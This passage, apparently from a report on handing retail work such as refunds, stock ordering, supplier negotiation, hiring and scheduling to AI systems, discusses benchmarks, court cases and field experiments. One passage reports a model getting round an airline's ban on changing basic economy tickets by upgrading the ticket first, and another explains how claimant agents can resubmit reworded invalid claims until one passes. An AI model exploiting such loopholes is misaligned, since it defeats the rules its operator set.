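They also come from the companies that sell the models, and from a test with a short, tidy rulebook. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later extension of that test, made the agent find the rules for a bank's customer support among about 700 documents. The best models tested at its release completed roughly a quarter of the tasks when given one try at each. Few companies keep their refund policy in one short document, so an agent that follows clear rules perfectly may still fail to find the one that applies.

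A test's answer key can also be wrong. Anthropic described a task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades and changes to upgraded tickets, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing it. The test counted this as a failure. The customer would have been grateful, though the airline might have wanted to close the gap in its policy.

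The original *τ-bench* checks the database and whether the agent has passed on certain required information. An agent that correctly leaves an order unchanged but wrongly promises the customer a refund next month could therefore pass.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot on Air Canada's website made a mistake of this kind in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about fares from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said the reduction did not apply to travel already completed.

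Moffatt bought his tickets, flew, and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. He sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the difference. He declined the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small disputes.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason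 why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

In February 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had relied on the answer. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a long-established ground for damages, and awarded him about C$651 plus interest and fees, for a total of about C$812.

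The ruling does not bind other courts. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before language models were common in customer service. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company that answers customers through a machine is liable for careless answers, much as it would be if they came from a leaflet or a clerk.

This exposes a gap in Larkfield's £50 approval limit, which restricts what the agent can pay but not what it can promise. An agent without access to the payment system could still tell a customer that a £400 sofa qualifies for a refund, and Larkfield might have to honour that promise. To close the gap, Larkfield could have the agent quote the policy from an approved text, or have a program check each message for promises of money before the customer sees it.

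### When the customer has an agent too

Customers seeking refunds may now be using AI as well. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, uses an agent called Fo to return online purchases. She told CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that she used to skip such returns because they were too much trouble, and that Fo had got her $250 back. Another user's agent searched his email and found a $60 claim from a legal settlement. Meta advertises that its Muse agent can file refund claims and cancel forgotten subscriptions.

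Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, estimates that tedious dealings with companies cost Americans $165 billion a year in lost time and fees. Some of that is income for the companies. A retailer that promises refunds within 30 days in practice pays only the customers willing to write in, and it sets its prices on that basis. If AI agents make claiming almost effortless, the retailer will have to pay more of the refunds it already promises.

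Some firms, including Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, have responded by banning agents from carrying out transactions for consumers, according to CBS News. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the Groundwork report, says companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. Companies also have less self-serving reasons to block them. An agent with a customer's password and card details is a security risk, and its maker may earn commission by steering the customer towards particular products.

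Blocking AI agents may not stop the claims for long. Wajo, the company behind Fo, has human assistants who take over when a business has no website or blocks agents. A retailer that blocks the software may then get a phone call from a person, which costs more to answer than a chat.

Repeated invalid claims are a greater danger to an automated refund desk than honest claims. A person whose claim Larkfield refuses will usually stop after one or two attempts, but a claimant's AI agent can reword an invalid claim and submit it 20 times at almost no cost. If Larkfield's agent wrongly accepts 3 invalid claims in 100 and judges each attempt independently, the chance that it refuses all 20 is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 54 per cent, by the same multiplication as in pass^*k*. The claimant therefore has a 46 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

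Ordinary software can prevent most of this by matching each claim to its order, finding the earlier refusal and sending the second attempt to a clerk. As the number of persistent agents grows, the clerk will have more exceptions to handle, and Larkfield will be more tempted to let its own agent handle them.

Klarna now has a role on both the business and customer sides of these exchanges. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns for customers over WhatsApp and iMessage. The assistant drafts email replies and waits for the customer's approval, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, and only a small group of early users has it. When one of them returns a pair of shoes, Klarna's assistant may be making the claim to a shop that uses an AI agent for customer support.

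## How do AI systems come to handle purchasing and stock?

Shops let software decide when to reorder goods decades before they let it answer customers. Much of this software follows a single rule, which is to order more of a product when its stock falls to the reorder point:

reorder point = expected demand during the delivery time + safety stock

Safety stock is a reserve against late deliveries and unusually high sales.

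Suppose Larkfield sells an average of 12 kettles a day and its supplier takes 10 days to deliver. Larkfield expects to sell 120 kettles while it waits. The standard deviation of daily sales, which measures how far they typically stray from the average, is 5 kettles. If each day's sales are independent of the other days', the standard deviation over 10 days is 5 × √10, or about 16 kettles. For a 95 per cent chance that the stock lasts until the delivery, Larkfield needs a reserve of 1.645 times that figure before rounding, or 26 kettles. The software therefore orders more when 146 kettles (120 + 26) are left, including any already on their way.

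An unreliable supplier makes a larger, more expensive reserve necessary. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of two days, the combined uncertainty is √(10 × 5² + 12² × 2²), or about 29 kettles, and the reserve grows from 26 kettles to 47.

Software that sends these orders without anyone's approval has the highest degree of delegation, even though it uses no AI. A manager who doubts an order can check it with a calculator.

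A machine-learning forecast replaces the average in the formula with a prediction for each product, shop and day. It can detect that kettles sell faster in cold weather or before Christmas. The reserve then depends on the size of the forecast's errors, so halving the errors also halves the reserve, from 26 kettles to 13. The manager can no longer redo the calculation herself, because the prediction draws on thousands of past sales. If Larkfield ran out of kettles for a week, the records show no sales for that week, and the program will predict too little demand unless someone corrects for this.

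An AI agent can also use information that arrives as text. When the supplier emails to say that deliveries will take two weeks longer, older software keeps using 10 days until someone changes the setting. An agent can read the email, change the delivery time to 24 days and order at once, because the reorder point has risen to 328 kettles. The formula is the same, but the agent now supplies the delivery time, so if it misreads the email, the order will be wrong even though the software calculates correctly.

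### When people overrule the ordering system

Most firms still let managers override tools of this kind, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). That makes sense if the managers have information that the system lacks.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) compared an automated system's advice with what managers actually ordered in five stores of a supermarket chain, covering 19,417 combinations of product and store. Managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones. How far they did so depended on factors such as a product's shelf space and the number of units in a case relative to its usual sales. The managers seem to have allowed for the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that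 a fuller shelf might bring, both of which the system ignored.

Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied similar ones to the system's advice. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while holding similar amounts of stock. The managers' overrides had in effect trained a system that needed fewer overrides. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers lose real authority as the system acquires the information that gave them that authority.

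A manager who departs from the system's advice may also be wrong. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on another ordering system, found that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it had not. The researchers attributed this to bias. Ordering early can be right in one store and wrong in another, so it can be judged only by its effect on profit.

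Kesavan and Kushwaha measured the effect of letting buyers overrule an automated stocking tool at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The tool flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the tool's forecasts used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. The buyers rejected the tool's choices more than half the time and kept the parts. For 12 months, the company respected these overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, in a trial covering more than 30,000 products.

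The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The net effect was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline. The tool has no sales history for a new part, but a buyer can ask the manufacturer about demand. Manufacturers see early demand before independent retailers do, because dealers repair cars under warranty and buy the parts from manufacturers. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchanged such information all the time.

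This experiment tested only one kind of override, keeping a part that the tool would have dropped. In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare-parts chain could intervene earlier, by changing the demand forecast that the inventory algorithm used. Profitability was on average 4.92 per cent higher than when the company relied on the automated system alone.

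The result is easier to understand from the errors. If the software's forecast is wrong by ε and a merchant changes it by η, the variance of the new error is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η).

The second term is the noise the merchant adds. It is positive whenever she changes anything, so random adjustments worsen the forecast even if they average out to zero. Her changes improve the forecast only if they tend to offset the software's errors strongly enough to outweigh that noise. According to the study's web appendix, the merchants added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130 by cancelling errors, a net reduction of about 1,768.

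About two thirds of the overall profit gain from the merchants' changes to the forecasts came from the tenth of products that had earned the highest total margin in the previous year. The next tenth produced most of the rest. On some low-margin products, the changes slightly reduced profit. The merchants nevertheless changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, which suggests that they spent much of their time on changes that added no profit.

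The two experiments gave people different jobs, so they don't prove that adjusting a forecast is always better than overriding a decision. But both suggest that Larkfield could let the software reorder kettles that have sold steadily for years, while a buyer adjusts the forecasts for new products and the few products that earn the most. If the software referred orders to her based only on their size, she would review many large, predictable orders and miss small orders for new products, where she has the most to add.

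### Walmart's chatbot and the small suppliers

The reorder point determines when to buy, but someone still has to agree on the price and terms. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and its buyers have never had time to negotiate with all of them. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that about a fifth of the deals were standard agreements that missed possible savings. Hiring more buyers would have cost more than they could save.

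In early 2021 Walmart tried a chatbot from Pactum, a negotiation software company, on 89 suppliers in Canada. These suppliers provided things Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services, rather than goods it resells. The chatbot could ask for later payment dates and in return soften the clause that let Walmart end a contract at will. It could also offer a supplier the chance of more business in exchange for a lower price.

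Pactum built the negotiation scripts from scenarios that Walmart's buyers supplied. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (2023) describes tools of this type as deterministic, meaning that they produce no surprise results. The buyer defines the acceptable trade-offs, and the chatbot then presents the options to a person at the supplier without the buyer's involvement. This gives the chatbot less freedom than a language model would have if it were given a budget and told to get a good deal.

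In Walmart's pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, or about 57, in an average of 11 days. The company had aimed for 20 per cent, according to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an account by the supply chain association ASCM. The average saving was 1.5 per cent. These suppliers would usually have been given a standard contract, so the pilot shows that the software did better than no negotiation, but not that it bargains as well as a human buyer.

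Walmart then took the chatbot to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022 it was closing deals with 68 per cent of suppliers and saving an average of 3 per cent. Darren Carithers, a Walmart vice-president, said the company set the requirements and the system reported the result at the end, according to Lidovky.cz's Czech report *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí* (2023). The same report says Target, a rival chain, was not using AI to negotiate with suppliers.

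In April 2023, the work was still limited to smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart used but did not sell, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Later that year, MIT Sloan Management Review reported that the chatbot had moved from the smallest suppliers to medium-sized ones, with average savings of 7 to 10 per cent. The article doesn't explain why savings rose from 3 per cent. Larger suppliers may have had more to concede, or Walmart may have counted savings differently.

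*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that by 2025 the software was negotiating resupply terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. If these were goods for Walmart's shelves, as the description suggests, the chatbot had gone in four years from negotiating over shopping carts to handling part of the retailer's main business. Procurement Magazine wrote in July 2026 that Walmart used Pactum "at scale" for payment terms and price discounts. The article is promotional and gives no figures on Walmart's use, so it is better evidence that Walmart still uses the software than of how much it does.

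Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* claims more than 50,000 supplier negotiations and more than $21 million in discounts for the company's current product, or roughly $420 a negotiation. A buyer's working time on a single supplier could easily cost that much. The figure excludes the value of paying later. Pactum calculates that taking 10 extra days to pay for $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash, though suppliers go without that cash for those 10 days.

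Pactum also says that 82 per cent of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. The Program on Negotiation reports a weaker result for the Canadian pilot, in which 83 per cent of the suppliers that closed deals spoke favourably of the experience. That figure excludes suppliers that refused. Many small suppliers had also never had a chance to negotiate with Walmart before, so they may have had no experience with a human Walmart buyer to compare with the chatbot.

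### When both sides send an agent

In Walmart's negotiations, a person at the supplier still read each offer, but this may change. The chief executive of Genuine Cable Group, an American company that was training its own chatbot in 2023, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expected many of his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with him.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested a market where AI agents did both the buying and the selling. It recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025, gave each a $100 budget, and had its Claude model interview them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then listed the goods, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system. They never went back to the people they represented for advice or approval. Anthropic said it did not think companies should use agents this way in the real world.

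The agents traded in four separate runs of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participating employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, meaning that the employees handed over the goods afterward. It used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees didn't know which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey.

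Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with an average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These averages may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding promising trades. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

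The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals at an average of 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals Opus made. Some deals could still have been unfair, since those that favoured the buyer and those that favoured the seller could cancel out in the average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run. That split could easily arise by chance, but with so few people the survey could also have missed a real preference.

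Even a careful participant would have struggled to spot the loss, because a $38 bicycle sale looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the same buyer would have paid $65. A company with a purchasing agent has the same difficulty. Suppose Larkfield lets its agent pay up to £22 for a kettle, and the supplier's stronger agent gets it to pay £21.90 every time when it could have paid £20. No exception reaches Larkfield's buyer because the agent has stayed within its limit. On 4,380 kettles a year, Larkfield overpays by about £8,300. To find out, Larkfield would have to do what Anthropic did and have another person or model negotiate for the same goods.

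Agents can also pay a fair price for something the buyer doesn't need. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A stock system connected to the agent would have flagged the duplicate.

### What purchasing agents may do alone in 2026

Pactum says that its customers set the rules before a campaign starts, with different limits for each region, category or business unit. The agents can make and accept offers within those limits, and anything outside them goes to the customer's staff. Revilla and Saenz's account of Walmart supports the claim that some companies let such systems close deals alone. Revilla and Saenz also describe Maersk, the Danish shipping company, where the system negotiated better prices with a supplier over repeated rounds but a person approved the final agreement.

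The limits on what companies delegate are partly commercial. A June 2026 Procurement Magazine piece about Pactum, which otherwise argues for delegating more, accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement. Pactum reports that only 63 per cent of the smaller suppliers contacted start a negotiation.

Less is public about stock. Walmart says its agents help to anticipate demand and decide where to keep inventory, and that they adapt continuously to conditions. Walmart doesn't say in its statement which of those decisions a person approves, or how many the agents make. "Help" could mean anything from making suggestions to a planner to sending out lorries without the planner's knowledge.

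Walmart has been more specific about agents that buy from it. According to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, it announced in October 2026 that shoppers would be able to register an AI agent on their accounts and either approve each purchase or give the agent a spending limit. *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*, from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt, gives $50, $100 and $200 as example limits. Shoppers can track the agent's purchases separately and withdraw its access at any time, and the agent never sees their card details. These permissions are for household shopping, so they are little evidence of what Walmart lets its own purchasing systems spend.

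## How are hiring and shift scheduling handed over?

When Larkfield's hiring software passes over a good applicant, most of the loss falls on the applicant, and Larkfield may never notice. This differs from purchasing mistakes, such as the purchasing agent overpaying for kettles, where Larkfield bears the loss.

Hiring consists of several steps, and an employer can hand over each of them separately.

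| Step | What an AI system can do | What this can settle before anyone makes an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Write the text and choose who sees it | Who applies |
| Screening | Check applications against the job's requirements | Who drops out at once |
| Ranking | Score the rest and put them in order | Whose application a recruiter reads |
| Interview | Ask the questions and record the answers | What the recruiter knows about each person |
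| Offer | Recommend someone and draft the letter | Which choice the recruiter would have to argue against |

The order of the steps varies, and some employers interview almost every applicant before ranking any. One experiment let an AI shop manager hire staff, but in the cases below a person still makes the offer.

### The top of the list

Suppose Larkfield advertises five jobs on its support desk and receives 1,000 applications. At two minutes each, the recruiter would need 33 hours to read them all. She has the software rank them and reads the first 30, which takes an hour. The other 970 applicants now have no chance of a job, whatever she would have thought of them. This happens even at the lowest degree of delegation, where the software only makes a suggestion and rejects nobody.

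Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well. Thirty applications picked at random would include about three of theirs. If the software's top 30 includes 15, it does five times better than chance, and the recruiter can easily fill her five posts. She has good reason to be pleased with the software and no reason to read further, so the applications of the other 85 suitable people go unread. In one experiment, recruiters who had a good AI tool stopped checking its advice.

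She could check the ranking with little extra work by reading 20 applications picked at random from the other 970. Based on these figures, she should find one or two suitable people among them. If she finds eight, the ranking is much worse than the top-ranked applications suggest.

A short list also magnifies small biases. Suppose two equally qualified groups of 500 apply, scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the software marks one group down by a fifth of a standard deviation. A recruiter who read the top half of the list would see about 270 people from the favored group and 230 from the other, but one who read only the top 30 would see about 18 and 12.

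Applying elsewhere helps an applicant less if other employers use the same model. Suppose a suitable applicant has a 15 per cent chance of reaching the top 30 at each of ten employers. The chance that nobody reads her application is 20 per cent (0.85<sup>10</sup>) if the ten rankings are independent, but 85 per cent if they are identical. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that different language models have correlated biases, and that some groups are therefore excluded across employers more often than others.

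### Audits of CV screening

Concern about biased screening predates language models. Dastin reported in 2018 that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) includes this case in its history of the field. Researchers now test language models much as they test human employers, by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which is chosen to suggest a particular race or sex.

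*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for gender and racial bias, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. An earlier bias towards white applicants also gave way to either no gap or one in favour of Black applicants, with the significant gaps ranging from 0.37 to 3.01 points. An employer that audited its screening model two years ago could therefore be wrong about even the direction of bias in the model it uses today.

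*Beyond the Name* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still infer ethnicity from an anonymised CV, mainly from the languages the applicant lists. It also warns that audits can mistake a quirk of the test for discrimination. For example, a model choosing between two CVs may favour one because of its position on the page. An auditor can detect this by swapping the CVs and repeating the test.

A system that only summarises CVs can also introduce bias. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested summaries of synthetic CVs and found that the factual parts stayed stable when the name changed, while the bias was concentrated in the evaluative wording. A summary could get every date and job title right but call one applicant "solid" and another with the same CV "outstanding", and an auditor who checked only the facts would miss the bias.

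These tests use invented applicants and general-purpose models. They don't show how a commercial product behaves once an employer has configured it, or whether the recruiters it replaces were fairer.

### AI interviews

The evidence on interviews is stronger because it comes from a randomized experiment with real applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on the experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

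The AI agent spoke to applicants by phone, told them at the start that it was an AI system, and used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
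|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

In relative terms, AI interviews raised offers by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent. Yet 61 per cent of the recruiters the firm surveyed had predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality.

Among people who started work, 82 per cent stayed for a month, whether AI or a human had interviewed them. The AI interviews led to more lasting hires because they led to more hires, not because those who started were more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started the job were 6 per cent more likely to stay if AI had interviewed them, but in the paper this figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

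Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI agent collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The recruiters may also have been more lenient. They scored AI-led interviews slightly higher, although those applicants did no better on the standardised tests. But if leniency had let in weaker people, more of them should have left early, and they did not. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive either.

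When AI held the interview, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score went with a 10-point rise in the chance of an offer when the recruiter had held the interview, and about a 7-point rise when AI had. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the test and the recordings gave recruiters information they could verify, so the AI agent did not control the outcome even though it controlled the conversation.

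This checking took time. Among successful hires who applied remotely, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with the AI agent and 19 with a human interviewer, even though the AI agent reached applicants sooner. The obvious next step for an employer with a backlog of recordings is to let the AI system score them too.

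The savings were also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's prices. About 5 per cent of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent because the system failed. Still, when applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI agent, perhaps because it was available at any hour.

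The jobs were entry-level, in an industry where many people leave within a year, and the firm interviews almost everyone who applies. The result may not apply to an employer filling one senior post. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from the American company Workday. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and he concluded that no person had read his application. The hour is weak evidence that AI rejected him, because a fixed rule can reject an applicant at any time, and ordinary software can send a recruiter's decision hours after she made it.

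Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. His case rests on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday replied that it only supplies software. Its spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she let him amend it. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes how he then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In July 2024 Lin allowed the case to proceed on that basis. Federal anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and earlier courts had held agents liable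 when employers delegated to them traditional functions, which include rejecting applicants and advancing them to an interview.

Lin relied on what the software allegedly did. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her finding that, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way." In effect, Mobley claims that Workday's customers kept formal authority over hiring while the software held real authority.

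The ruling did not establish that this was true, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the existing age group. She has set a hearing for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

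Much of the dispute is now about whether the applicants' experiences are similar enough to judge together. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* summarises the plaintiffs' main argument that Workday gave all its customers the same screening technology, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's reply. The three features at issue compare a CV with a job advert, score how well an application fits, and search for past applicants. Workday argues that two different companies built them, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence they assessed most of the 15,000 people.

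Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for the company because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of applicants. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look much the same even if the features had raised the rejection rate. Records of where the software ranked each applicant and which applications a recruiter then opened would be better evidence.

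### Shift scheduling

Employers also use software to schedule the people they hire. A scheduling program typically forecasts how much work each hour will bring, calculates how many staff are needed, and fills the shifts at the lowest cost that contracts, availability and rest breaks allow. It doesn't need a language model. If Larkfield's warehouse expects 480 parcels between two and three on Friday afternoon, and a packer handles 40 an hour, the program starts with 12 packers.

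The program then compares the cost of having too many packers with that of having too few. A thirteenth packer costs £13 for the hour. Without him, up to 40 parcels could go out late, costing £0.80 each, or £32 in total. If he would be either fully busy or idle, the program should add him when the chance of needing him is more than 13/32, or about 41 per cent.

This calculation leaves out how an unpredictable roster affects the packer. If the forecast drops on Wednesday, the program can cut three hours from his Friday shift and save Larkfield £39. But if replacing him would cost £1,500, the cut loses money when it raises his chance of quitting by more than 2.6 percentage points. Larkfield can have the program include a charge for late shift changes, but someone has to estimate that charge.

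The shift manager also knows things that are not in the program, for example that one packer has an exam on Friday, that a new recruit needs an experienced colleague beside her, and that roadworks will delay the afternoon lorry. She can enter some of this as rules, and an AI agent that reads messages from staff could collect more. Some of it should perhaps stay out of the system, because a packer who tells his manager about an illness may not want it in a database.

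A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap suggests that steadier rosters can pay for themselves. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) covers 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. Stores chosen at random made shift times more consistent, gave more staff regular hours and let staff swap shifts through an app. Their sales rose by about 7 per cent relative to the other stores, and their labour productivity by about 5 per cent. Some of these stores also added staff at busy times, so stability may not account for the whole gain. The researchers traced much of the disruption to head office changing promotions and deliveries at short notice, which a better forecast of customer numbers would not have prevented.

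Managers still need to know when to change a roster the software has produced. As with the car-parts buyers, the best reason is information the program lacks, such as a large order a customer has just phoned in. A manager who always adds a packer on Fridays, just in case, is probably correcting for demand the program has already accounted for, using better data. But a change that lowers profit slightly may be right if it lets someone get to a hospital appointment.

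In an OECD survey, 90 per cent of American managers reported having at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. These tools also include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so the figures don't show how many managers let a program set the roster.

### Rules in the EU and California

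The European Union's AI Act classes many employment systems as high-risk, including those that filter applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best shifts to the fastest packers would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that fills shifts using only contracts and stated availability may not be.

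Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems, keep the systems' logs, and inform workers before using a system on them. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals, so a supplier can't easily avoid these duties by arguing that its software only ranks CVs.

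These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers must also tell the worker in writing that they used the system.

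National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding against her. The law requires this check only when the employer relies "primarily" on the software, but it doesn't define the word, so an employer could claim that the finding was only one factor among several and skip the check.

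The law does not cover hiring. An earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The 970 applicants whose applications Larkfield's recruiter never read therefore have no right to the human review that the new act gives a packer whom software marks for dismissal.

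## Why are small delegated tasks underestimated?

Businesses can underestimate a small task by thinking about one case when the system will handle thousands. An employer may see software that ranks applications as a way to save its recruiter some reading, and a retailer may see an automated refund as a £40 decision. Businesses can also misjudge a task because the trial was short, because one system repeats its mistakes, or because the work involved more judgement than anyone had written down.

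### The stake in one refund

Suppose a retailer much larger than Larkfield receives 3,000 refund requests a day, averaging $45 each, and its clerks approve 70 per cent of them. It gives the work to an AI agent, which approves 73 per cent. The agent pays 90 more refunds a day than the clerks would have, which costs the retailer an extra $4,050 a day, or about $1.5 million a year.

A supervisor who reads 50 of the agent's decisions a day probably won't notice the increase. She would expect 35 approvals at the old rate and 36 or 37 at the new one, and chance typically moves that number by about three. Across all 3,000 requests, chance moves the total by only about 25, so anyone who counts the approvals should clearly see an increase of 90 within days.

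The supervisor's mistake, called the per-case fallacy, is to assume that the whole delegation puts no more at stake than a single decision does. Approval limits can encourage this mistake. A $100 limit applies to each refund separately, so most of the extra payments would fall under it, but a cap on the day's total could catch them.

The $1.5 million is not necessarily a loss, since the clerks may have been refusing valid claims. The savings also grow with volume. If the agent saves $2 of labour on each request, it saves about $2.2 million a year and could be worth having even if every extra refund were a mistake. The retailer makes an error only if it compares a year's savings with the risk in a single refund.

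### What 300 clean cases prove

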